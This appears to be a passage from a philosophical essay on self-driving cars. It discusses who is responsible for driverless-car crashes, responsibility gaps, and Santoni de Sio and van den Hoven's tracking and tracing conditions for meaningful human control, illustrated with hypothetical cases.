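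Sparrow and Howard recognize that a car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. They expect engineers to close that gap quickly, and think governments should choose the policy that saves the most lives regardless. This is a reasonable way to make law, which often ignores individual differences. For example, someone who drives unusually well after three drinks still has to obey the alcohol limit. But saving the most lives is a less convincing reason to blame a careful driver, who may pose no more risk to others than the machine would.

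A driver also needs an alternative to driving herself. A woman in central Phoenix choosing between driving across town and hailing a Waymo has a moral reason to hail one, though a bus might be better still. The figures have very little bearing on someone in a village that no driverless taxi serves, or someone whose commute is mostly on the freeway. They also don't show that a driver should buy a partly automated car, because the cars in these comparisons had no human supervisor.

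For most people, then, the evidence supports Nyholm and Smids's milder duty, to switch or take extra precautions, better than it supports a ban. Sparrow and Howard themselves doubt that governments could outlaw all human driving at once, since people keep their cars for about a decade. They think governments are more likely to stop the sale of new cars with manual controls, or to make it illegal to drive a car manually on public roads if it can drive itself. The second rule would at least apply only to people who have the safer option, but in late 2026 hardly anyone does, because most privately owned automated cars still need a human to supervise them.

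## Who is responsible when no human is driving

Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but if a driverless car is at fault in a crash, the injured person has no driver to blame. Other people helped put the car on the road, and philosophers disagree about which of them should answer for the crash, and for what.

An imagined case makes it easier to compare their answers. A woman lends her self-driving car to a friend, who sits in the back and reads. A man lawfully crosses the street ahead, carrying a large mirror. The software classifies the reflection as open road, the car brakes too late, and the man dies. The company had tested the car thoroughly and met every standard, the owner had installed every update, and the regulators had carefully examined the company's evidence. Nobody had particular reason to expect this failure. The candidates for responsibility are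 the friend, the owner, the programmers, the manufacturer, the society that allowed the car onto its streets, and the car itself.

### The person in the car

The friend might be responsible if she had a duty to watch the road and step in. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) write in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that occupants would have a moral obligation to watch if self-driving cars cut accidents by 15% and watchful occupants could cut deaths by another 15%. The duty would make the cars much less useful, since nobody could nap, ride home drunk or send the car off to park, and people who can't drive still couldn't travel alone. But it could make sense while the technology is developing.

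Requiring occupants to watch the road and intervene makes less sense as the cars get safer. German cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If a self-driving car has one every 2 million, a person who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would have to keep watch for about 133 years, on average, before an accident occurred. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that many people could concentrate under those conditions, and they expect the danger to be hard to foresee anyway. An occupant might also cause an accident by overriding a car that was driving safely. Liu points out that she could drink before the trip so that nobody could expect her to take over, although the law traditionally treats this as recklessness.

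Even an occupant who notices the danger may be too slow. In the mid-2010s, Lin cited simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings, compared with the one or two seconds available in a typical accident, and Liu relied on the same figure. The 40 seconds was a maximum, and the experiments are now old. The result also depends on what the researchers measured, since a person can grab the wheel well before she understands what is happening. But the argument against the duty doesn't depend on such a large number, because an occupant who takes five seconds is still too late if she has two.

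If occupants typically can't prevent these accidents, it is false to say that the friend's inattention killed the man with the mirror. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin borrow an argument from the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who hold that a criminal conviction publicly labels someone a wrongdoer, so the state must make sure the label is accurate. Convicting the friend would be a kind of defamation, and a particularly bad one because it would carry the state's authority. The duty is therefore legitimate only while people have a real chance of intervening.

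The years in between remain difficult. Suppose attentive occupants could prevent one in ten of the remaining accidents. The duty would save lives, but in the other nine cases paying attention would have made no difference. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin limit the duty to dangers that the occupant could reasonably have anticipated in time. This is fair, but after each crash a court would have to decide whether an attentive occupant could have prevented it.

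### The owner and the part played by luck

The owner wasn't in the car, but she chose to have a self-driving one, knowing it might hurt somebody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think this could make her responsible to some extent even if nobody has a duty to intervene. They then consider whether she would be responsible for the man's death or only for the general risk of using such a car.

The way we judge human drivers suggests the harsher answer. Most drivers have at some point looked away from the road or driven a bit too fast. Usually nothing happens and we treat it as a small mistake, but if a child runs out at that moment, we treat it as a major moral failing. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that luck can make this much difference, though only if the driver did something wrong. A careful driver who kills a child will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If he could have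 stopped had he not been going 10 mph too fast, he has reason to blame himself greatly, although he had no control over whether a child ran out.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that every driver is at least slightly at fault, because even careful driving puts other people at some risk, and many trips are unnecessary. Nagel's view would therefore imply that luck affects blame in every fatal crash, even a careful driver's, and even most defenders of moral luck reject that implication. They also find it absurd that luck should make no difference to blame when someone's conduct is perfect but a large difference when it is very slightly worse. They conclude that an owner whose car kills someone is no more to blame than an owner whose identical car doesn't.

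Nagel could answer that taking a small, widely accepted risk isn't a fault, so the careful driver is blameless. But this wouldn't support blaming the owner. If using a well-maintained self-driving car isn't a fault, then by Nagel's rule bad luck can't turn it into one.

The owner does share the risk with every other user. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore propose that all users pay for the accidents together, through a tax or mandatory insurance that might depend partly on how far each of them travels. The scheme would cover only cars that are up to date, well maintained and free of tampering. If a million such cars each travelled 10,000 miles a year and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the rate for Waymo's cars in the company's analysis, they would have 6,700 injury crashes a year. At an average cost of $100,000 per crash, each user would pay $670 a year, or 6.7 cents a mile.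 Without the scheme, users whose cars crashed would pay an average of $100,000 per crash and the rest would pay nothing.

The idea also works for driverless taxis, where the company would pay and presumably add about 67 cents to the fare for a ten-mile ride. Society as a whole could pay instead, which is how Matthias expects people to deal with accidents that nobody controlled. Charging the users seems fairer, because pedestrians, though they gain if cars hit fewer of them, would otherwise help pay for a danger that other people impose on them.

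An insurance payment may not satisfy the dead man's family. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but nobody is a suitable target. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, raises this as a worry about the shared scheme. The gap is a good reason to expect public anger after such crashes, but wanting to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves it.

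### The manufacturer and its programmers

The manufacturer is the most obvious candidate, since it designed and sold the car. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's main objection is that manufacturers might stop developing cars that would save lives if they had to bear most of the responsibility for crashes. Even a 5% reduction in road deaths would save hundreds of people a year in a country like the United States, and the two philosophers consider this a strong moral reason for the state to limit manufacturers' liability. They would not remove it altogether, because companies need some incentive to keep improving their cars and should answer for knowingly selling a dangerous one, as Ford did with the Pinto.

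This argument assumes that the state may promote a technology because it saves lives overall, which Lin finds troubling. At the time, about 32,000 people died on American roads each year. If self-driving cars halved this number, they might do so by saving 20,000 people while 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived died. A liberal state is not supposed to sacrifice some people's lives for the benefit of others.

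Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that principle but deny that it applies here. Whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the risks when it is made, regardless of how things turn out. A traveller who flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat has made a sensible choice, even if the plane crashes. In a country of 320 million people who all face the same risk, halving 32,000 yearly deaths lowers each person's annual risk of dying this way from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The risk also falls for the 4,000 who die, since nobody could have identified them beforehand.

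Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin acknowledge that the reply works only if the cars don't raise the risk for some identifiable group. Liu's argument about fleets is a reason to check whether they do, since a rule like the one about helmets shifts danger onto such a group. Riders with helmets would probably still be safer overall, because the cars would avoid many other crashes. But a company that wants protection from liability because its cars are safer should have to show which groups they are safer for.

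Liu is also suspicious of the practical objection, because companies expect to make money from these cars and have the resources to cope with strict rules. Lawmakers should therefore be slow to weaken responsibility for their sake. How much liability would deter a manufacturer is an empirical question, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin leave others to design a suitable form of partial liability. Their insurance scheme could help if insurers charged more for models that crash more often, because buyers would then have a reason to prefer safer ones.

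None of this shows that the company or any of its programmers deserves blame for the mirror crash. The programmer's job was to write code that performs well, the manufacturer's was to sell a car without serious defects, and on the facts of the case both did their jobs.

### When everyone has done their duty

Liu thinks discussions of responsibility often go wrong at this point because they confuse different ideas. He uses four senses of the word that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished. Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as the company's duty to test its software. Causal responsibility means only that something brought about a result, so a storm can be responsible for a flood. Liability-responsibility depends on whether the law recognises an injury that someone must answer for. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what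 law and morality require, deliberate about it, and act accordingly.

A human driver who carelessly runs someone over is usually responsible in all four senses. Liu compares responsibility to a rope, whose strands we rarely notice while they all pull in the same direction. In the mirror crash, no single party is responsible in all four senses. The car caused the death but can't deliberate about morality. The owner, the programmers and the managers can, and they have duties, but none of them drove into the man.

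When a driverless car causes harm, people usually look for somebody who failed in a duty. Liu argues that this can't make up for the absence of a driver, because failing to do something is different from causing harm, and because harm can occur even when everyone does what their role requires. Giving overlapping duties to designers, manufacturers and maintenance staff doesn't help, since they might all fulfil those duties too.

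Human drivers already cause deaths that are nobody's fault. When a careful driver kills a child without failing in any duty, most people call it a tragic accident. Self-driving cars may change the proportion of such crashes. If software removes most of the crashes that drunk or distracted drivers cause, there will be fewer crashes in total, but a larger share of them will be nobody's fault.

It can also be hard to say who caused a crash. *Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"*, a teaching text, includes a case in which a self-driving car stops at a green light for a crossing pedestrian and a human driver hits it from behind. The commentary first names the driver as the direct cause, but then finds that the pedestrian, who set off the chain of events, seems to have contributed most. So causal responsibility may not give the single clear answer that makes it attractive.

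Liu also warns against insisting that somebody must be responsible. People have a word for wrongdoers escaping punishment, "impunity", but no good word for the opposite error of punishing people who did nothing wrong. The closest he finds is "scapegoat". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a related problem a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and its maker. If the self-driving car in our case had a stop button, the friend in the back seat could easily be blamed for not pressing it, although she had no reason to.

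When a self-driving car kills someone, the law could compensate the family without looking for a culprit. Liu sees the practical advantages, but he worries that a legal system that treats a death as mere damage fails to recognise that someone was wronged. He suggests that the people who benefit from the cars (occupants, programmers and manufacturers) should have to justify the risks they impose on others and account for the consequences, whether or not they caused a particular crash. This is close to the shared scheme of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, except that the beneficiaries would have to explain themselves as well as pay.

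### The car as a junior partner

Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, thinks it makes no sense to hold a machine responsible, because it can't suffer from punishment. Nyholm also rules out holding a self-driving car responsible, but he bases this on what kind of agent the car is.

Nyholm distinguishes several levels of agency. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings. An agent that also follows rules, like a player in a game, has principled agency. If somebody supervises it and can stop it or take over, its agency is "supervised and deferential". Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism and defend or change one's conduct in response. A self-driving car heads for a destination, obeys traffic rules and defers to the people who can stop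 or update it, but it can't discuss whether it was right to keep going. He compares it to a small child, though a child can act in many more situations.

The comparison also supports his main claim that the car doesn't act independently. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If her father asks her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, they are collaborating, even if she does most of the work. A self-driving car is like the child with the rake, because a passenger chooses its destination, while engineers and lawmakers determine how it drives.

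In a collaboration like this, the partner who does most of the work may not be the responsible one. Nyholm imagines an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he planned the robbery and supervises it. For automated cars, we should therefore look for the human supervisor. If a driver is watching a partly automated car, ready to take over, it makes sense to hold her responsible. Tesla took this position after the 2016 crash with the white truck, when it described the customer as "always in control and responsible". If the company monitors its cars and updates them when it dislikes how they drive, we should look mainly to the people who make and update the car. Google took some responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus that same year.

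Nyholm would identify the supervisor in other cases by asking who can start or stop the car, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who can best observe its behaviour, and who understands in general terms how it works. In the mirror crash, the answer to nearly all of these questions is the company. The friend chose the destination and the owner has property rights in the car, which Nyholm thinks can also matter, but neither decided how the car would respond to a reflection.

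He also points out that unpredictability doesn't remove responsibility by itself, which weakens Matthias's argument. A person who chooses to use a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does, even though she can't predict or control it.

It is less clear that the car and passenger are collaborating. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people act together only if each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Two friends who go for a walk together meet these conditions. But the passenger only intends to use the car to get home, and the car can drive there without intending anything about the two of them.

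We could instead see the car as an instrument, even if it is also a simple kind of agent. People already use guard dogs and horses this way. A trainer who sells a guard dog has to train it properly and warn the buyer about the risks, and the buyer has to keep it away from strangers. The company and the owner could have similar duties, probably stricter ones, since engineers can shape a car's behaviour more than a trainer can shape a dog's. This keeps most of what is useful in Nyholm's view without requiring the car to be anyone's partner.

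Supervision is also a weaker form of control than the example of the rake suggests. The father can stop his daughter before she hits the neighbour's window, but the car company may learn about the mirror problem only after somebody has died, when an update can only protect others. And in a partly automated car, the driver may be a supervisor in name only if she can't stay alert or react in time. Nyholm's test would then pick out the person whom Elish calls a crumple zone. Nyholm accepts that real gaps could arise if people lost control of their machines altogether, but not in the ordinary cases he discusses. There, he thinks the hard problem is dividing responsibility among several humans.

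### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think the debate has focused too much on blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, they describe four kinds of responsibility that can be missing, for different reasons.

Matthias worried about the culpability gap, where everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Learning software and the number of people involved both contribute to this gap. A single car may depend on a manufacturer, a software supplier, data from other drivers, a standards body and a traffic authority, each controlling only a small part of what happens. The same problem existed in large bureaucracies long before it arose with computers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can always excuse themselves will take less care, and that victims will find it harder to get compensation or to make sense of their anger.

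Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people, who may only want to understand. The widow of the man with the mirror might ask the engineers why the car didn't stop. If the engineers can't interpret their software, or the company won't let them talk about it, she faces a moral accountability gap.

Officials have a similar duty toward citizens, called public accountability. A government can fail in this duty if it relies on a private company's software and can't explain how it works. A regulator who approved the car without being able to assess the evidence would be in this position, though the regulator in our case was not.

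The last gap concerns active responsibility, which is forward-looking. Engineers and managers have a duty to prevent harm, but they may not recognise it or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who sincerely believes her product benefits the public and that its side effects are not her concern.

These distinctions are useful because one gap can exist without the others. In the mirror crash, nobody may be culpable, but the company can still explain what went wrong and fix it. Conversely, a court could convict a careless test driver even if the company never explains why its car needed her to intervene.

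A single remedy may not be enough to close these responsibility gaps. Being able to explain the software after a crash doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the crash. An explanation isn't always necessary either, because a manager who releases a car knowing that it is too unpredictable is culpable for releasing it. Automatic compensation helps victims, but a rich company can pay and carry on as before. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to prevent the gaps by designing cars, companies and rules together for meaningful human control.

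### Doubts about the gap

Other philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare intelligent machines to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept similar failures by machines, as long as the technology reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible.

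Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. They object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning for a learning machine is still disputed. They also don't want experts to settle the question alone, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors decide what counts as medical negligence. This is a fair objection to letting carmakers set the threshold, but it has less force if a legislature sets it after public debate and the company meets it.

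In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) similarly attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to advanced machines.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) takes the more moderate view that such gaps may exist but need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that an unproblematic gap makes no more sense than a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. If a responsibility gap is by definition a lack of responsibility where there ought to be some, Champagne has a point. But if it just means that a machine did harm and nobody is to blame, Königs can reasonably ask whether it matters, because the definition leaves that open. For example,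 if a self-driving car slightly dents a parked car and the repairs are paid for, there may be a gap that nobody needs to worry about.

Danaher goes further and defends some responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, every option has a serious moral cost, and he thinks it can be good to let a machine choose if this spares a person the guilt. The argument doesn't apply to the mirror crash, where nobody faced a tragic choice. It fits Lin's crash dilemmas somewhat better, although the car's programmers might still feel guilty about the rule they chose.

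The philosophers Hindriks and Veluwenkamp offer the most thorough criticism of the idea of a responsibility gap, which they want to replace. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that either the harm is blameless or it is appropriate to blame the designers, manufacturers or regulators indirectly. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. This follows if a gap means that blame is appropriate but nobody is an appropriate person to blame.

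They think the real problem is control. In their view, engineers should build machines whose risks are morally acceptable, and a machine that falls short has a "control gap". The 2024 article defines this as a difference between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it ought to have. A self-driving car that can steer and brake but can't reliably recognise a person in its path would presumably have such a gap. This approach moves attention to something engineers can fix before anyone dies. It also seems to leave the old disagreement partly unresolved, because someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable and who should answer when a company gets this wrong.

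*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Judging by the first name, the problem may sometimes be a lack of knowledge. If five companies supplied parts of the car and blame each other, the victim's widow may be unable to find out who was at fault, even though somebody was. Better crash records could solve that problem, but they couldn't close a gap that exists because nobody was at fault.

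A company might also offer to take responsibility. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can close a responsibility gap simply by declaring themselves responsible. A declaration can plausibly commit a company to explaining the crash and paying for it, but it is much harder to see how it could make the company deserve blame, since claiming to be at fault doesn't put the company at fault.

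### The same crash under each view

None of these philosophers discusses a man with a mirror, but their views imply fairly definite answers.

| View | Who is to blame for the death? | What should happen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matthias | Nobody, which leaves a responsibility gap | Society bears the loss |
| Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin | Nobody | All users pay through a tax or insurance |
| Liu | Nobody failed in a duty | Those who benefit justify the risk and account for the result |
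| Nyholm | The company is the first place to look | Divide responsibility by asking who supervised the car |
| The car as an instrument | Nobody, if the risk was low and everyone took due care | Treat it as an accident |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Possibly nobody | The company and regulators explain, and prevent a repeat |
| Simpson and Müller | Nobody, if the risk was as low as feasible | Accept it as we accept a bridge collapse |
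| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | Nobody, if the risk was acceptable | Check whether the car had a control gap |

Most of the views agree that nobody deserves blame, but they disagree about whether this is a special problem and what people still owe the family. Nyholm's view is compatible with this agreement, because his questions identify who should answer for the car, and a person can be answerable for a death without being at fault.

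The agreement depends on nobody having been negligent, which is much easier to assume in a thought experiment than to establish after a real crash. It also holds only for the first crash, because once the man has died, the company knows that mirrors can confuse its software. If it leaves the cars on the street without a fix and another one hits somebody carrying a mirror, even Matthias could blame the company, because it knew about the danger and could have taken them off the street.

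## The two conditions for meaningful human control

After the mirror crash, people at the company know what can go wrong with the car and that others will rightly blame them if they let it happen again. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want at least one person to be in roughly that position before anyone gets hurt, a condition they call tracing. They also want the car to respond to the considerations that matter morally, which they call tracking. They derive both conditions from a theory about how one person controls her own actions, and several problems with their account arise because a self-driving car involves many people.

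### Why being in the loop is not enough

Being "in the loop" doesn't guarantee control, even for someone who makes a deliberate decision. For example, a remote operator might help a driverless taxi get past a blocked lane by looking at the camera image and approving a path around the obstacle. If the taxi then hits a cyclist who had been behind a parked van, her deliberate decision contributed to the crash. But she lacked the information she needed, and she had no influence over the software that should have detected the cyclist once the taxi was moving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe both problems in general terms and add that a person may also lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances.

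Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the debate about free will to find out what kind of control is missing in such cases.

### Why they build on compatibilism

A theory of control over cars would be of little use on either of two views about free will. Philosophers called libertarians believe that responsibility requires a special power outside the causal order. If they are right, people might not remain responsible for a decision they hand to a computer. Free will sceptics also think responsibility would require something like this power, but they deny that anyone has it. On their view, an engineer is never morally responsible for a crash, however careless she was.

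Compatibilists drop this requirement. Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume held that an action is free if it comes from the person's own desires and not from outside force. This is too broad, since someone with a serious mental disorder may also act on her own desires. Present-day compatibilists therefore look for a capacity for rational control, which a person could perhaps exercise through a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose Fischer and Ravizza's version of compatibilism as a promising starting point without trying to prove that compatibilism is true, so they offer little to persuade a reader who rejects it altogether.

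### Guidance control

In a 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza say that a person has guidance control over an act if the mechanism that produces it, such as deliberation or habit, is "moderately reason-responsive" and her own.

Suppose a woman with agoraphobia sees a stranger collapse in the street. She knows she should go out and help, but her phobia keeps her indoors. Her mechanism doesn't turn a strong reason into action, so she lacks guidance control. A driver sees the same stranger and drives on because he is late for work. If he would have stopped for his brother, his mechanism does respond to reasons, and he is responsible for ignoring this one. The imagined case shows what his actual mechanism is like even though his brother wasn't there, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

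The ownership condition deals with people whose mechanism responds to reasons but isn't their own, for instance because somebody has brainwashed them. Fischer and Ravizza think a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She has to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for this, and base these beliefs on her evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result, because she knew the toss was random when she decided to rely on it.

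The coin resembles a car in that the person relies on something outside her own head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go much further and treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a person's mind can extend into the tools she uses. This lets them ask whether the whole mechanism, including the software, responds to reasons and belongs to somebody in the right way.

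Treating a driverless taxi like a notebook that extends one person's memory is a bold step, because the notebook serves only that person, while the taxi carries out the plans of a passenger, a company and a legislature. When someone acts alone, their own reasons guide the act and they can take responsibility for it. With a taxi, the legislature's reasons might guide the car while only an engineer understands what it does and accepts responsibility for it.

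### From reason-responsiveness to tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge to define reason-responsiveness more precisely. In their illustration, a man is watching a Wimbledon final on television, and Federer is about to beat Nadal. While the man is in the kitchen, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The man comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and turns off the television, convinced that Federer is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The man's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know who won.

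Nozick can explain why. For a person to know something, he requires that:

1. it is true;
2. she believes it;
3. if it were not true, she would not believe it;
4. if it were true, she would believe it.

The man fails the third test because he would have believed that Federer had won even if Nadal had come back to win. To pass the fourth test, the person must also believe the claim in slightly different situations where it is still true, so the test adds a requirement even though the claim is already true. Someone who passes both tests has a belief that follows the facts, much as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature.

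Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to both the system's picture of the world, which has to follow the facts, and its behaviour, which has to follow people's moral reasons. Their tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to demonstrate and verify that it is. The number of devices or layers of software between a person and the final effect does not affect whether a system meets this condition.

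They compare a system that fails this condition to a person acting under the influence of a powerful drug or a phobia. Her mind still causes what she does, but she doesn't have rational control over it.

### Wolves, huskies and pedestrians

An image classifier can give the right answers for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one that learned to tell wolves from huskies and classified new pictures without a mistake. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures but not the husky pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to recognise them in many different settings without mistaking a husky for a wolf in any of them.

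The same tests work for a car that has to recognise pedestrians:

1. When a pedestrian is ahead, the system reports a pedestrian.
2. If no pedestrian were ahead, in a wide variety of settings, it would not report one.
3. If a pedestrian were ahead, in a wide variety of settings, it would report one.

A good test score doesn't guarantee that a system meets the tracking condition. Suppose engineers test a detector on 10,000 street scenes, half of them with a pedestrian. In 4,900 of the 5,000 scenes with a pedestrian, the pedestrian is on a striped crosswalk, and only 100 of the 5,000 scenes without one contain a crosswalk. A detector that only looks for stripes gets 9,800 scenes right, or 98%, but it misses every pedestrian who crosses somewhere else and reports a pedestrian at every empty crosswalk. The engineers could discover this by testing it specifically on the unusual scenes.

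Tracking requires the car both to recognise the pedestrian and to do what the relevant reasons support. The table lists some hypothetical changes to a scene in which a car approaches a woman at a crosswalk.

| If this were different | A car that tracks would | What it has to follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The woman were a picture on a bus shelter | Carry on | The facts |
| She were in a wheelchair, far from any crosswalk | Still recognise her and avoid hitting her | The facts |
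| She were a police officer waving traffic through | Carry on, with care | The moral and legal reasons |
| The city lowered the speed limit on her street | Approach more slowly | The moral and legal reasons |

Whether people can rely on a device also depends on what they know about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a cockpit fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high. A crew that knows this can still tell how much fuel is left, but a new crew that hasn't heard about it can't. Similarly, an experienced owner may know that her partly automated car brakes late behind motorcycles and allow for it. If she lends the car to a friend without mentioning this, the friend and the car together no longer respond properly to motorcycles, even though the software hasn't changed.

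### From ownership to tracing

A drunk driver who causes an accident may be unable to respond to reasons at the time. We still hold him responsible, because he could respond to them earlier, when he decided to drink even though he knew he would be driving. Philosophers say that his responsibility "traces back" to that decision. If a stranger had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to the stranger rather than the driver.

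These cases concern human choices, whereas a car crash may also involve software and people who have never met. In earlier work, van den Hoven discussed pilots whose aircraft have a system that automatically steers away from other planes. A pilot should check, before she needs it, that the system will let her do what she ought to do. If she could have checked but didn't, and then can't prevent a collision, her responsibility traces back to her failure to check. She also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they let her down, responsibility may trace back to them instead. Designers therefore have a duty not to make the pilot's check unreasonably difficult.

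Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine this idea with Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition. A system satisfies the tracing condition only if at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward her because of those effects and her role. A system that nobody understands in this way resembles a brainwashed person, who may respond to someone else's reasons rather than her own.

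The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the engineers who designed a partly automated car know that its camera often loses the lane markings when the sun is low, but don't feel responsible for this because the law says the driver must supervise. The driver knows that people will blame her for a crash, but after three trouble-free months she thinks the camera can handle low sun. One evening the car drifts into a cyclist. Nobody both expected the danger and felt responsible for preventing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between knowledge and a sense of responsibility among programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap.

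That conclusion is a little hard to reconcile with their definition. The engineers may not feel responsible, but they are surely in a position to understand that a cyclist's family might blame them. If being in a position to understand is enough, they satisfy the tracing condition and there is no gap. If they have to be actually aware of their responsibility, a company could create gaps by encouraging its engineers not to think about it. The first reading seems better for assigning blame, but the second is more useful for preventing crashes, because somebody who doesn't realise that a danger is her responsibility is unlikely to do anything about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing should ensure there are people able and motivated to stop bad outcomes, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

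### Control without a driver

Neither condition requires a driver. A driverless taxi could satisfy both if it responded to the right reasons and somebody at the company understood the taxi's abilities and their own responsibility for it. The people in control could be far away and have made their decisions months earlier.

Recent work on other systems reaches similar conclusions. Nathan Wood argues that weapons can remain under clear human control without live supervision if people set strict enough limits beforehand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, discuss an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and looking only at overall patterns would miss too much. They propose that she tell the agent in advance which rules and values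 to follow and when to ask for help, then inspect what it did and revise her instructions. A taxi company could similarly decide in advance where its cars may drive and when they must stop and call a human.

This kind of control depends on good instructions and follow-up. Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways it can fail, which also apply to a taxi that drives into a construction zone. The company may never have said what the car should do there. Its engineers may have turned a sensible policy into bad software. The car may have failed to follow sound instructions, or the company may have ignored earlier records of the same mistake. Each failure suggests that different people are responsible.

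### Changing the road instead of the car

Engineers usually try to improve tracking by improving the car, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that changing the road can work too. A vehicle that can't safely deal with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road keeps them out of its way. They suggest separate lanes for automated and traditional vehicles. Separate lanes wouldn't be enough on an ordinary city street, where pedestrians still have to cross, so the idea fits a fenced busway or a freeway better.

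Separate lanes can be a cheap and reliable way to gain control, but Liu's worry about cities applies here. Banning pedestrians from a street improves the tracking of every car on it, but even if the ban meets the tracking condition, it could still be unfair to the people who used to walk there.

The fence also raises a problem for the counterfactual test. If a child climbed over it, the car would not respond to her. Whether the car then fails the tracking condition depends on how unlikely a situation must be before it no longer counts, and the theory doesn't specify this. A sensible designer would probably ask how often children climb such fences.

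### Control without safety, and safety without control

Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon that can't follow the laws of war is still under control if a commander knows this and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. Suppose the managers of a taxi company, who know exactly how their cars behave, program them to drive at 45 mph past a school where the limit is 25. By the same reasoning, these cars are under meaningful human control. They respond to the managers' reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and the managers are clearly responsible.

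A fleet might also have very few crashes even though nobody can say which features of the road its software responds to, or nobody accepts responsibility for it. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system that doesn't track human reasons isn't under meaningful human control, no matter how efficient it is or how worthy the goals it achieves. Waymo's low injury rate is evidence about how its cars respond to pedestrians, but it therefore can't show by itself that the company meets both conditions.

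They also call meaningful human control a necessary condition for a system to be morally good. This is hard to accept without qualification. Imagine that one fleet meets both conditions and kills 50 people a year, while another covers the same distance, fails one of the conditions and kills 10. The first fleet has a real advantage, because someone can answer for the deaths and is better placed to prevent the next one. But 40 extra deaths a year is a great deal of harm to accept for that advantage. It seems more reasonable to treat control as one important value among several, particularly since a company that understands its cars can usually make them safer more easily.

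### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a car to follow human reasons but, as Baum and colleagues note, doesn't specify whose, although the meaning of control depends on this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a partial answer for cars. An automated car should always be able to obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, and it should sometimes follow unwritten conventions that protect road users' interests. Perhaps it shouldn't follow an individual driver's interpretation of those rules.

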